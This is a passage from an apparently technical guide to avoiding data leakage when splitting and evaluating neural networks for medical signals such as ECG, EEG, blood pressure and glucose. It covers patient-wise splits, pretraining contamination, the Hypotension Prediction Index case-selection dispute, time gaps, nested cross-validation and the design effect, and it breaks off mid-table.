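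Synthetic oversampling makes a rare class more common, typically by blending two similar examples of it into a new one. A developer would need 48,000 synthetic windows to balance the patch's 6,000 abnormal windows against its 54,000 normal ones. If the developer creates them before the split, some will blend a training patient's window with a test patient's, and a patient-wise split cannot correctly assign such a window to either set. Synthetic windows in the test set also make abnormal rhythms look far too common. With the patch's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, raising the share of abnormal windows from 10% to 50% raises the share of correct flags from 64% to 94%.

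### Filters that use the future

Most developers filter a signal to remove drift and noise. A filter in a real-time device can use only the samples recorded so far. Researchers who work with finished recordings often run the filter forwards and then backwards, because the second pass cancels the delay from the first. Razmara, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Best Practices in EEG Analysis*, recommend this zero-phase filtering for offline work and note that some developers prefer minimum-phase filters, which have less delay, for real-time use.

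The backward pass carries information from later samples to earlier ones. A simple smoothing filter shows how much:

yₜ = 0.9 yₜ₋₁ + 0.1 xₜ.

If the signal x is zero except for one spike, the forward pass gives zero until the spike arrives. After the backward pass, the output five samples before the spike is 0.9⁵ = 59% of its peak. A network meant to warn of seizures could therefore detect traces of a seizure in windows from just before it began. Splitting by patient doesn't prevent this, because the leak occurs within each recording. The developer has to test with the filter that the device will run.

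Scaling can cause the same problem. A developer who divides each ECG by its standard deviation over the whole night uses hours of data that a patch won't yet have recorded at midnight.

### One person under two numbers

A patient-wise split relies on the patient numbers, which can be wrong. Ugail and colleagues used a public depression dataset with separate folders for patients and healthy controls. The numbering overlaps, so "S1" is a different person in each folder. They added the diagnosis to each number, giving MDD_S1 (for major depressive disorder) and H_S1, and ended up with 56 usable participants.

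A patient-wise split keeps two people with the same number together, so merging them doesn't by itself cause leakage. But it makes any per-person score invalid. If a program averages the network's output over all windows from "S1", it combines a depressed person with a healthy one, and either diagnosis it compares the average with will be wrong for one of them.

Splitting by patient number can still leak data if one person has two numbers. Suppose someone wears the patch in March and returns in September as patient 61. A 70/15/15 split has a 2 × 0.70 × 0.15, or 21%, chance of putting one visit in the training set and the other in the test set. The standard split of the MIT-BIH heartbeat database separates two recordings from one man in this way. Developers should therefore identify recordings from the same person before splitting, for example by matching birth dates and hospital numbers.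 If the data no longer contain these, a network trained to identify the training patients can help. When it assigns nearly all windows from a "new" patient to one training patient, someone should check whether they are the same person.

Copies across public datasets are harder to find. *NS-Copilot* (2026), which describes a system that runs brain-signal models, includes an audit for such copies. Dataset names aren't unique, so the audit compared the accession numbers that a repository gives each dataset. Accession numbers weren't enough either, because one large group of participants, the Healthy Brain Network, appears under nine of them. A developer who combines public datasets therefore has to trace each one back to its participants.

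### Test recordings in the pretraining data

Many recent networks start from a foundation model, which someone else has trained on a very large collection of recordings, mostly without labels. The device developer then adapts it with a smaller labelled dataset. Splitting that dataset by patient keeps the test patients out of the adaptation, but they may already have been in the pretraining data. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes this problem and excludes all recordings in its test datasets from the pretraining collection. A patient with several recordings could still be in both the pretraining and test data, unless the developer also removes that patient's other recordings from the pretraining data.

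In the most serious case in the recent EEG literature, a model had trained on labelled test data. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) checked the pretraining data of several models against the datasets used to test them. The released version of BIOT had trained with labels on 20 of the 24 case folders in the CHB-MIT seizure dataset. Those folders supplied 88.6% of the test examples, so the result is mostly a score on training data. The paper keeps the result in its table with a warning mark. It distinguishes this leakage from pretraining on different recordings of the same kind, which also helps a model but is legitimate.

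It is more common for pretraining data to overlap with test data without including the labels. *NOMAD-EEG* (2026) lists three models pretrained on the Temple University Hospital collection, which is also the source of four popular test datasets. REVE's developers removed the recordings in two of those four datasets before pretraining. None of the three models trained on the test labels, so none could have memorised a diagnosis. But each had learned to represent signals from the hospital's equipment, and perhaps from the test patients themselves. A model in a medical device won't have learned from its customers' signals in this way.

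How much this inflates scores is unclear. Outside medicine, *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that one benchmark included three datasets on which the foundation models had been pretrained. On the other datasets, the best foundation model's advantage was only 0.3% to 14%. In a separate comparison on Spanish energy data that the models had trained on, the foundation model Chronos had 40% lower error than the best conventional model. These are different tests, so the gap between their results is only suggestive evidence of inflation.

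ECG and pulse-wave models need the same check. The blood-pressure dataset PulseDB is compiled from two hospital collections, MIMIC-III and VitalDB, so it shares patients with the training data of a model pretrained on either.

One remedy is to choose test data from outside the usual pretraining collections, as *Brain4FMs* (2026) did where possible for its EEG benchmark. Data left out of pretraining can still influence a model indirectly. According to *NS-Copilot*, the developers of the BrainOmni model kept a dementia dataset out of pretraining but evaluated the model on part of it. They could see those results while making design choices, so the dataset was no longer a completely fresh test. The safest test set for a device consists of recordings that its maker collected after the foundation model came out and never published.

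### Differences that come with the diagnosis

A patient-wise split doesn't remove confounds either, as Little pointed out. Take the ten-year age gap between patients and controls in the Alzheimer's recordings. If ages within each group had a standard deviation of eight years, a network that estimated age perfectly and knew nothing about dementia would have an AUROC of

Φ( 10 / (8√2) ) = Φ(0.88) = 0.81

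on new people from the same study. Developers can check for this by fitting a simple model to age and sex alone and reporting its score next to the network's.

Differences between hospitals or recording devices can also leak the diagnosis. Suppose a clinic records all the patients with one amplifier, and a university records all the controls with another. Each amplifier has its own background noise, so the network can diagnose new people by recognising the amplifier. No split of the data fixes this, and holding out one site would leave only one class in the training set. The researchers would need to record both groups at both sites, with the same equipment and in mixed order, and could then hold out a whole site as a test.

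The order of tasks matters because the signal also changes with time. If everyone in a stress study rests for ten minutes and then does mental arithmetic, the electrode gel will be drier during the arithmetic for every participant. A network can learn to label late windows "stress", and this rule will also work on held-out people. Researchers can prevent this by alternating rest and arithmetic several times and varying which comes first.

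### The block-design dispute

Spampinato and colleagues reported 82.9% accuracy at identifying pictures from brain waves. Their test pictures came from the same blocks of time as the training pictures, so a network could score well by recognising the block. Their paper began a long argument over blocks of this kind.

Li and colleagues (not the team that studied heartbeats) tested this explanation in *Training on the test set?* (2018). When they kept all trials from a block out of training, accuracy on that block fell to chance. When they used labels that differed between blocks but were unrelated to the pictures, accuracy was nearly perfect. The problem was worse when they left slow drift in the signal, as the original study had done by omitting a filter.

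Spampinato's group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They objected to the random order and argued that temporal correlations in EEG last seconds, not minutes. They also repeated one of the critics' tests, giving block labels to randomly ordered pictures. This inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in Li and colleagues' recordings.

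The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because drift depends on the equipment, the electrodes and the person. But the lower figure comes from new recordings, so it doesn't show how much of the original 82.9% was due to drift. The claim that correlations last only seconds also fits poorly with the watermelon experiments and with earlier evidence that they last several hundred seconds. On balance, the critics have the better case about the original score, because holding out whole blocks is the direct test and the high accuracy disappeared under it.

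Defenders of block designs may be right that blocks produce a clearer brain response. Researchers can keep that benefit by showing each kind of picture in several blocks at different times, varying the order for each person, and holding out whole blocks for testing. A patient-wise split alone wouldn't be enough if everyone saw the blocks in the same order.

### Choosing test cases by their outcome

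A developer can also inflate a score by using the outcome to decide which moments to test. The best-documented example is the Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, which warns during surgery that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low. It uses logistic regression rather than a neural network, turning a weighted sum of 23 features of the arterial pressure wave into a probability. The monitor shows the result as a number from 0 to 100 and sounds an alarm above 85.

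FDA authorised the software in March 2018. Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software*, a copy of the agency's decision summary, gives an AUROC of 0.95 and a specificity of 99.8% in 52 patients, and 0.88 and 99.4% in another 204. Specificity that high means almost no false alarms, which would be remarkable in an operating room, where blood pressure can fall because of sudden bleeding or something the surgeon does.

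*Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) traced this to how the developers had chosen their cases. The developers defined hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. For each event, they took a reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was then. For each non-event, they took the reading from the middle of a 30-minute period in which pressure stayed above 75 mmHg.

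Every non-event reading in the test was above 75 mmHg, so an alarm that simply went off below 75 would have had a specificity of 100%. In use, pressure often falls to 72 and recovers, but the test contained no such cases.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen showed the effect with simulated pressures, and it is easy to reproduce. Suppose pressure averages 75 mmHg before events, with a standard deviation of 8, and 85 mmHg at other times, with a standard deviation of 10.

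| Non-events in the test | AUROC of current pressure | Sensitivity of an alarm below 75 | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.78 | 50% | 84% |
| Only those above 75 mmHg | 0.88 | 50% | 100% |

The alarm is the same in both rows. Separating patients would change neither, because the developer applies the same selection to the test patients.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen also suspected that the selection had damaged the index. A model trained on these cases would learn to rely on current pressure instead of the other information in the wave. This was partly speculation, since the algorithm is secret, and not all the evidence supported it. In an earlier study co-authored by Vistisen, the index had an AUROC of 0.926, against 0.807 for current pressure. Enevoldsen and Vistisen also couldn't explain why only the index's curve showed signs of the bias. Another group, which avoided the problem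 by taking all its readings 5 to 7 minutes beforehand, found a lower AUROC of 0.768, though from only 77 events.

The developers' side answered with Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. Several of these researchers work for Edwards. They pooled 2,022 patients and ran the original "backwards" analysis alongside a "forwards" one, which takes nearly every reading outside hypotension and checks what happens next. These are the AUROCs for patients with an arterial catheter:

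| Minutes ahead | Index, backwards | Index, forwards | Current pressure, forwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts hypotension accurately under either method. The AUROC fell only slightly, but specificity at five minutes fell from 95% to 84%, so there were about three times as many false alarms among non-events. The forwards test is also easier in one respect, which may hide part of the effect of the selection. It includes readings taken shortly before pressure drops, while the backwards test uses a reading exactly five minutes before.

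The last column is more damaging, because current pressure, which the monitor already displays, did at least as well as the index. Davies and colleagues object that any slowly changing quantity predicts itself, and show that heart rate does so too. That is true, and is autocorrelation again, but it is also why current pressure is the right baseline. Whatever the reason current pressure works, an anaesthetist gains nothing from an index that does no better than a number already on the screen.

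They have better arguments against the idea that the index merely copies the pressure. The index ranged from 7 to 98 when the pressure was 75 mmHg, and pressure accounted for 77% of its variance. They also defend leaving out the range from 65 to 75 mmHg as a "grey zone", a common practice when a diagnosis is uncertain. That may be reasonable for defining the outcome, but the original method also removed non-events based on the pressure at the time of prediction, when nobody can know whether the patient will recover.

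Finally, they warn that treating everyone at 72 mmHg would lead to overtreatment, since only 18% of readings at that pressure preceded hypotension within 15 minutes. However, an alarm set at 72 would also go off at lower pressures, where the risk is higher. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, compared the alarms directly in 100 patients. Hypotension followed 31.9% of the index's alarms and 32.9% of alarms at a threshold of 72 mmHg. A threshold of 73 agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time.

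Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared the index's pop-up warning with simple pressure alarms in 91 patients. The pop-up, which appears only after the index has stayed high for 40 seconds, was right 55.6% of the time. Pressure alarms between 70 and 75 mmHg were right 20% to 32% of the time, but the difference disappeared when low pressure also had to last 40 seconds.

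Some randomised trials have found less hypotension when doctors used the index. These results don't show that the index predicts hypotension better than blood pressure does, since an alarm at 75 mmHg might have prompted the same treatment. FDA (2023) later cleared a version with adjustable pressure targets and the same core algorithm.

The same baseline applies to neural networks for the same task. Chaari, Winski and colleagues (2025), in *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, trained a network on 20-second stretches of the pressure wave from a Swedish and a Korean hospital. They split the data by patient and kept non-events with pressures between 65 and 75 mmHg. For the last column of the table, they resampled the readings so that the average pressure before events differed from that before non-events by 5 mmHg in every dataset.

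| Dataset | Network's AUROC | Pressure threshold's AUROC | Network's AUROC with equal gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 0.644 | 0.619 | 0.725 |
| Korea, similar operations | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Korea, other operations | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.733 |

The network barely beat the threshold anywhere. It scored much higher in Korea only because pressures before events and non-events were further apart there (11 to 12 mmHg, against 2.4 in Sweden). When these gaps were equal, the three scores were nearly the same. A developer who chooses easy non-events can therefore raise the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.80 without improving the network.

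To avoid this, the developer should choose the moments to test without looking at what happens next, and only then label them. Chaari and colleagues came close by picking random times about three minutes apart and checking the next five minutes. But they dropped non-events if pressure fell in the minute after those five, which removes some of the hardest cases, and a device in use would have to make predictions for those too.

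## How to build the training, validation and test sets

The test set should differ from the training data in the same way that future use will. If a sensor patch will be used on new people, its test set should contain only people who are absent from the training data. A glucose forecaster that will learn from a wearer's first two weeks and then run on the same wearer for months should instead be tested on later data from the people it was trained on. The developer therefore has to decide on the intended use before splitting the data.

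### Choosing the split by intended use

| Future use | What to hold out | What can stay in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new patient | All recordings from some patients | Other patients |
| A new hospital or sensor | All patients from one hospital, or all recordings from one sensor model | Other hospitals or sensors |
| A later time in a known patient | The last days of each patient's recordings | The same patient's earlier days |
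| A new patient after calibration | All recordings from some patients, scored only after the calibration period | Other patients (the calibration data are an input to the device) |
| The next event in a monitored patient | One whole event and the recording around it | The same patient's earlier events |

Holding out a hospital usually tests the device on new patients, staff and equipment at once, as a sale to a new hospital would. Holding out a sensor model may not test it on new people, because the same people may also have worn the sensor model used in training. Platte and colleagues' networks did much worse on an unseen phone when the person carrying it was also new. If future buyers will be new to the device, the developer has to hold out both their kind of sensor and the people who wore it.

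In *Take it Personally*, Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) held out whole days. They used pulse waves from the smartwatches of 24 people, who together reported 3,066 times in daily life whether they had just felt an intense emotion. The first 30% of each person's days formed the training set, the next 20% the validation set and the last 50% the test set. People tend to answer fewer questions as a study goes on, so a test set with only the last 15% of days might have contained very few answers.

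They then compared three kinds of training data: the person's own early days, other people's data, or both. The test days were the same each time, so any difference in score came from the training data. Using the person's own data mattered more than pretraining the network on a large collection of unlabelled recordings. When they held out all of a person's data, the pretrained network did no better than naive baselines. A company therefore could not use a test on known users to justify selling this detector to new ones. Part of the benefit of personal data may come from learning how often each person answers "yes", which varied a lot.

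Kilic, Nawar and colleagues (2026), in *Cylindrical Geodesic Flow Matching for Quasiperiodic Physiological Signal Transformation*, tested their network on new patients after calibration. The network takes chest vibrations recorded at the collarbone and estimates what a sensor on the breastbone would have recorded. They divided 13 people into training, validation and test sets of about 50%, 25% and 25%, and repeated this with four random divisions. In each test session, they calibrated the network on the first 512 heartbeats and scored it only on the later ones. The first beats came mostly from periods of rest, while the later ones included recovery from stress, so the test covered conditions the network hadn't been calibrated for.

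At 70 beats per minute, 512 beats take a little over seven minutes. The score therefore applies to wearers who put on both sensors for seven minutes at the start of every session. A maker who plans to ask for one minute needs to test with one minute. (Kilic and colleagues also tried 32 to 64 beats, and their method kept its advantage over the alternatives.)

### The procedure

The steps are the same for every row of the table. Only the unit changes.

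1. Write down the intended use and the unit that will be new each time, such as a patient, a hospital, a day or a seizure. Divide these units, not windows.
2. Find all the recordings that belong to each unit. For patients, this includes finding people who have two patient numbers.
3. Choose the test units, at random where the intended use allows it. Save the list and store their recordings where the developers can't open them.
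4. Choose the validation units from the remainder in the same way.
5. Cut the recordings into windows, separately within each set. If one recording has to supply more than one set, divide the raw recording first, discard a gap at each border, and only then cut the windows.
6. Estimate the scaling, the fill-in values and the selection of features from the training set, and apply them unchanged to the other two sets.
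7. Train the network. Use the validation set to decide when to stop, to choose between designs and to set the alarm threshold.
8. Freeze the network, the threshold and the processing code. Then run them on the test set once.

The validation set should be split as strictly as the test set, even though nobody will report its score, because the developer uses it to choose the network. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of building the validation set from their recordings of people and watermelons. They always held out whole people or whole watermelons for the test, but built the validation set either from random windows or from whole people or watermelons. For the watermelons with the emotion timetable, validation accuracy was 86.1% on random windows and 22.2% on whole watermelons, where guessing gives 25%. Over all six combinations of recordings and timetables, random windows gave a validation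 accuracy of 69% to 100%, while the test accuracy was at chance.

A developer using the random-window validation set would have seen an excellent score and kept whichever network was best at recognising recordings. The developer would have discovered the problem only at the final test, after which the test set could no longer serve as unseen data for a corrected network.

The order in which the data is divided into sets and cut into windows also matters. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) compared several orders on vibration data from a machine bearing that ran until it failed. The network had to classify how far the wear had progressed. Nobody had measured the wear, so each window's label was its position in the recording.

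| What they did | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Shuffled single rows of data, then cut windows | 21.7% |
| Cut overlapping windows, then assigned them at random | 99.9% |
| Divided the recording into 16 chunks, assigned whole chunks, then cut windows | 13.0% |
| Did the same with 44 chunks | 30.0% |

Shuffling the rows before cutting windows destroys the signal, because each window then consists of unrelated moments. Cutting overlapping windows before splitting the data gave 99.9% accuracy. With 16 chunks, some classes were missing from the validation or test set, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 65% between training runs. With 44 chunks, every set contained every class, but accuracy was only 30%, while always choosing the most common class would have been right more than half the time. So the network had learned nothing useful, and the 99.9% was due to leakage.

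Shamim and colleagues assigned 70% of the chunks to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. Their method prevents windows in different sets from sharing samples, but it leaves no gap between adjacent chunks. In another of their datasets, with 100 simulated engines, they apparently cut the chunks without regard to which engine the data came from. If so, the 84% accuracy they reported there doesn't estimate accuracy on a new engine. In medical data, splitting this way suits only devices for patients whose data was used in training.

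The unit of splitting can be small if the intended use allows it. *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (2025), which decodes spoken words from brain waves, keeps blocks of four consecutive trials together so that adjacent trials in a block don't end up in different sets. This split doesn't test the decoder on a new speaker.

### Dividing 60 patients into 42, 9 and 9

Suppose the patch is meant to diagnose the lasting heart disease in new patients at the two hospitals in the study. Hospital A recruited 40 of the 60 patients and hospital B 20, and half the patients at each have the disease. Choosing 42 patients at random for training would be valid, but with sets this small it can leave the test set unrepresentative. There is a 17% chance that the nine test patients include nobody from hospital B with the disease, and a 15% chance that they include two or fewer sick patients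 or two or fewer healthy ones.

The developer can avoid this by stratifying, which means drawing separately from each combination of hospital and diagnosis:

| Group | Patients | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A, disease | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Hospital A, healthy | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Hospital B, disease | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Hospital B, healthy | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
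| Total | 60 | 42 | 9 | 9 |

In hospital B, 15% of each group of ten patients, sick and healthy, is 1.5, so the validation and test sets can't take equal numbers from each group. The test set gets one sick patient and two healthy ones, and the validation set gets two sick and one healthy, which keeps both sets at nine patients overall. The test set then has four sick and five healthy patients, six from hospital A and three from hospital B.

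For the version of the patch that flags abnormal rhythms, the developer should balance the sets by each patient's number of abnormal windows rather than by diagnosis, so that patients with many, few and none appear in all three. If the recordings differ in length, the 42 training patients won't supply exactly 70% of the windows. This doesn't matter much, but moving some of a patient's windows to another set to correct it would bring the leakage back.

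Balancing more characteristics soon becomes impossible this way. Adding sex and two age groups makes 16 combinations, with fewer than four patients in each on average. A computer can instead divide the patients at random 10,000 times, discard the divisions in which the sets differ too much in age, sex, hospital or diagnosis, and pick one of the rest at random. The developer can use anything known before training to judge the balance, but mustn't use the network's score.

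Balancing by hospital would be wrong if the maker wanted to sell the patch to other hospitals. All 20 patients from hospital B should then form the test set, which leaves the 40 from hospital A for training and validation. But only the test set would then measure how well the network works at a hospital it wasn't trained on. The developer needs a third hospital to measure this during validation too. Without one, the developer may choose a network that works well only at hospital A. The test will show this, but its results can't be used to choose a different network.

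### Gaps and block cross-validation

Two sets need a time gap between them when they both draw on one patient's recording, as they do when the device is tested at a later time or on the next event in a known patient. Sets with different patients don't need a gap.

Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation for this in 1994. It tests one observation at a time, discards the h observations on each side and trains on the rest. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) explains that this removes another 2h observations from training but still leaves as many test sets as observations. A recording of 1,000 windows would require training 1,000 networks.

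Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, extended this to hv-block cross-validation, which tests a block of 2v + 1 observations at a time. From a recording of n windows, each round uses

n − (2v + 1) − 2h

windows for training, unless the block is near either end. With n = 1,000, v = 50 and h = 40, a round tests 101 windows, discards 80 and trains on 819. A developer who moves the block along by its own length each time can cover the recording in about ten rounds.

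Racine had a different reason for testing on blocks, which was to find a method that would almost certainly pick the right model as the data grew. h-block cross-validation doesn't do this. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (2019) showed that Racine's argument wrongly assumed hv-block is a balanced incomplete block design, in which every pair of observations appears in the same test set equally often. hv-block can't meet that condition because two windows far apart never share a test block. Whether it would almost certainly pick the right model as the data grew is still an open question, but this doesn't affect its use for keeping training windows away from test windows.

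A related method, purging, removes training examples whose labels depend on the test period, as in the glucose forecasting of *PMB-NN*. If some training data comes after the test period, developers often also discard the stretch immediately following that period, called an embargo.

*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) shows how much the distance matters in a simulation. The series had 3,000 steps, and each label was the sum of the next 20 random changes, so nobody could predict it. The inputs were smoothed averages of past changes. The model copied the label of the training example with the most similar inputs. A valid test should find a correlation of zero between the model's predictions and the labels.

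| Steps excluded on each side of the test step | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.023 |
| 12 | 0.004 |

Li also ran five-fold cross-validation on the same data. The correlation was 0.318 with random folds, 0.004 with contiguous folds and 0.000 with contiguous folds and a gap of 20 steps. Contiguous folds removed nearly all of the correlation because only test steps near a border had training data close by. With five folds of 600 steps, about 5% of test steps lie within 20 steps of a border. The gap matters more with shorter blocks because a larger share of test steps lie near a border.

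### How long the gap should be

The gap between sets should be long enough that training labels and test inputs don't use the same measurements. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, a study of share prices, states that the gap must be longer than the sum of the input window, the forecast horizon and the time needed to confirm that the event happened. In that study the sum was 60 + 20 + 7 = 87 trading days, and Singh used a gap of 140 both between the training and validation sets and between the validation and test sets.

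Second, different measurements can still be correlated. Li recommends adding two to three times the half-life of the autocorrelation, which is the time it takes to fall by half. The developer should measure the half-life on the model's errors or on slowly changing features such as heart rate, not on the raw signal.

As an example, take software that uses two hours of glucose readings to warn of low glucose 30 minutes ahead. An event counts only if glucose stays low for 15 minutes. Suppose the autocorrelation of the errors halves every 40 minutes. The gap between the last training forecast and the first test forecast should then be

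120 + 30 + 15 + 3 × 40 = 285 minutes,

or 4 hours and 45 minutes. Three half-lives still leave a correlation of 0.5³ = 0.125. If the developer wants it below 0.05, it takes 4.3 half-lives, and the gap becomes about 5 hours and 40 minutes.

Two gaps of 285 minutes remove 2.8% of the data when each patient has two weeks of readings, but they would be longer than the whole recording if the patch were worn for a single night. The developer would then need more nights from each patient, because a shorter gap would leave some of the leakage in place.

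The full 285-minute gap isn't always right. Suppose the software retrains every midnight on everything recorded so far and then runs through the next day. Its inputs at 0:05 will legitimately include readings from the evening before, which were also in its training data. Here the developer needs to remove only the training forecasts whose outcomes weren't yet known at midnight, which are those made in the last 45 minutes. A company may instead train the software once and sell it for years. A gap of a few hours prevents leakage, but to check whether the software still works after six months, the company needs test data recorded six months after the training data.

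Leaving gaps between the sets also has drawbacks. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) points out that separating the folds in spatial data often means discarding training data and can turn the test into extrapolation, which may not be the model's purpose. The same can happen with time series. If a patient's heart rate rises steadily through the night, training data from the early hours may not include heart rates as high as those in the test set. That makes the test fair for a model that forecasts, but too hard for one that fills in missing values.

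*BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark built on recordings from animals' brains, uses two designs. In the first, 40% of each session's trials go into training, the next 20% into validation and the last 40% into testing, so the validation set separates the other two. A developer who uses this design can't retrain on the training and validation sets together before the test without losing that separation. In the second, five-minute blocks alternate between the sets, with 20 seconds between blocks. Longer blocks reduced leakage but made the test harder, because the signals drift during the session. The harder test is more realistic for a medical device that will run for hours after training.

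Splitting by blocks sometimes gives nearly the same accuracy as splitting trials at random. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compared a random split of trials with a split into five consecutive blocks per person, using recordings from light sensors that measure blood oxygen in the brain. Across 23 tasks, mean accuracy was 59.9% with the random split and 58.6% with blocks, and the evidence for a drop was weak (p = 0.068). One would expect a small effect in tasks that switch often between conditions. The benchmark identifies two tasks in which the mix of classes varied greatly between recording sessions, and leakage may have raised the random-split score in those tasks. The developer can't know in advance which case applies, but running both splits takes little extra work.

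### When nine test patients are too few

In the 42/9/9 division, four test patients have the disease. If the patch misses one of them, its per-patient sensitivity drops from 100% to 75%. Another random draw could have selected four patients whose disease is easier or harder to detect. A larger test set would leave fewer patients for training, which may make the network worse.

Grouped cross-validation avoids this trade-off by testing on all 60 patients instead of nine. The developer divides them into five groups of 12, balanced as before, then trains five networks, each on 48 patients, and tests each on the other 12. This procedure is enough if the developer has fixed every setting in advance, including the number of passes through the data.

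Usually the developer also wants to choose settings. If 20 designs compete on the same held-out patients and the developer reports the winner's score, that score is too high, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Li gives the size of this effect as up to about

s × √(2 ln N),

where s is the standard error of each score and N is the number of designs. With a standard error of 4 percentage points and 20 designs, this is nearly 10 points. The real figure is usually lower, since designs tested on the same patients tend to be lucky together.

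Nested cross-validation solves this with a second loop inside the first:

1. Set aside one of the five groups as the test group. This leaves 48 patients.
2. Divide the 48 into four groups of 12. Train each design on three of these and validate it on the fourth, until each has served once for validation.
3. Choose the design with the best average validation score and retrain it on all 48 patients.
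4. Test it on the 12 patients set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other four test groups, and combine the results.

Retraining on all 48 patients leaves no validation set for early stopping. The developer can either train for the average number of passes from the inner loop or hold out a few of the 48 patients to decide when to stop.

The most obvious drawback is computing time. With K outer groups, J inner groups and M designs, the developer has to train K × (J × M + 1) networks. Here that is 5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405, compared with 20 for a single split. At an hour per network, this takes 17 days instead of 20 hours on one computer. Another drawback is that the score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of design, rather than how well any one network works. The five outer rounds may choose five different designs, and the maker will sell a sixth network trained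 on all 60 patients. Finally, no patients are held back for a final test, so a developer who dislikes the result and changes the list of designs has already used all 60 patients in development.

Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, compared these methods on 72 people who had had knee ligament surgery. Each person hopped sideways 5 to 10 times while cameras and force plates recorded the movement, for 623 hops in total. Half of the people were afraid of another injury, and ten kinds of model, none of them neural networks, classified whether a person had this fear. All of a person's hops had the same label. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models.

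| Model | Hops split at random, 10 folds | Three groups of people | One person left out | One person left out, nested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The random split overstated accuracy by more than 20 percentage points for the two flexible models and by 6 for logistic regression. It also made logistic regression look far worse than the others, although all three had similar accuracy on new people. Testing on groups of 24 people gave slightly lower accuracy than leaving out one person at a time, probably because the models trained on 48 people instead of 71.

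Karbalaie and colleagues recommend the nested method because it reduces the bias from choosing settings. Their results don't support this advice, though it may well be good. Nested and plain results differed by at most 0.02, and only the nested version involved tuning, so the plain results had no such bias to remove. A fair comparison would have tuned the models in both versions and reported the best validation score in the plain one.

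Their scores on new people may also be too high. They started with 624 features per hop and used the labels to select ten of them before any cross-validation. They say that no information from the test folds influenced this choice, but they describe a single ranking on pooled data, and everyone in the study later served as a test person. If the ranking included all 72 people, this is the feature-selection leak from the previous section, and it affects all four columns. Nested cross-validation does not prevent this leak, because it protects only the choices that the developer makes inside the loop.

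The study also reports training times. The slowest model took 275 seconds per round with nesting and 143 without, or about 5.5 and 2.9 hours over 72 rounds. Validation with three groups of people took less than five minutes in total. For logistic regression, even the nested version took under two seconds. Leaving out one person at a time is therefore feasible for simple models, but for neural networks five or ten groups are usually more practical and avoid some of the problems that Little and Varoquaux raised.

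When a device will be used on later data from a patient it was trained on, cross-validation is more limited, because the training data should always come before the test data. The usual solution is to let the training period grow. With 14 days of glucose readings, the developer trains on days 1 to 7 and tests on day 8, then trains on days 1 to 8 and tests on day 9, and so on up to day 14. This tests half of the days, and the smallest training set contains the other half. Li proves that the share of data in the smallest training set and the share tested can't add up to more than 100% without training on data from after a test period. Testing 75% of the days would therefore mean starting with a network trained on only three and a half days, and its errors would make the average score worse than the finished device's. It is better to report the score for each length of training period than one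 average.

If a developer has 60 patients and can recruit more, they can use all 60 for nested cross-validation, choose a design, train the final network, and then test it once on patients recruited afterwards. This avoids the choice between a tiny test set and no held-out test set.

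## How much a held-out test set can show

A correct split removes the bias from a test score, but the score can still be very imprecise. In the 42/9/9 division, the test set has 9,000 windows from only nine patients, and precision depends far more on the number of patients than on the number of windows.

### The design effect

Give each test window a 1 if the network classified it correctly and a 0 if it didn't, so that accuracy is the average of these numbers. Write σ² for their variance and r for the correlation between two windows from the same patient. If the network does better on some patients than on others, r is positive. The variance of one patient's average over m windows combines m variances of σ² with m(m − 1) covariances of rσ²:

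[mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

If the m windows were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. A correlation of r between windows multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of windows by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Researchers who recruit people in groups use the same formula. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, for example, uses it to calculate how many students a trial needs if it randomises whole seminar groups.

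The patch in the first section was 93.5% accurate on 9,000 windows. With 1,000 windows from each of nine patients, the precision of that figure depends on r as follows:

| r | Standard deviation of accuracy between patients | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
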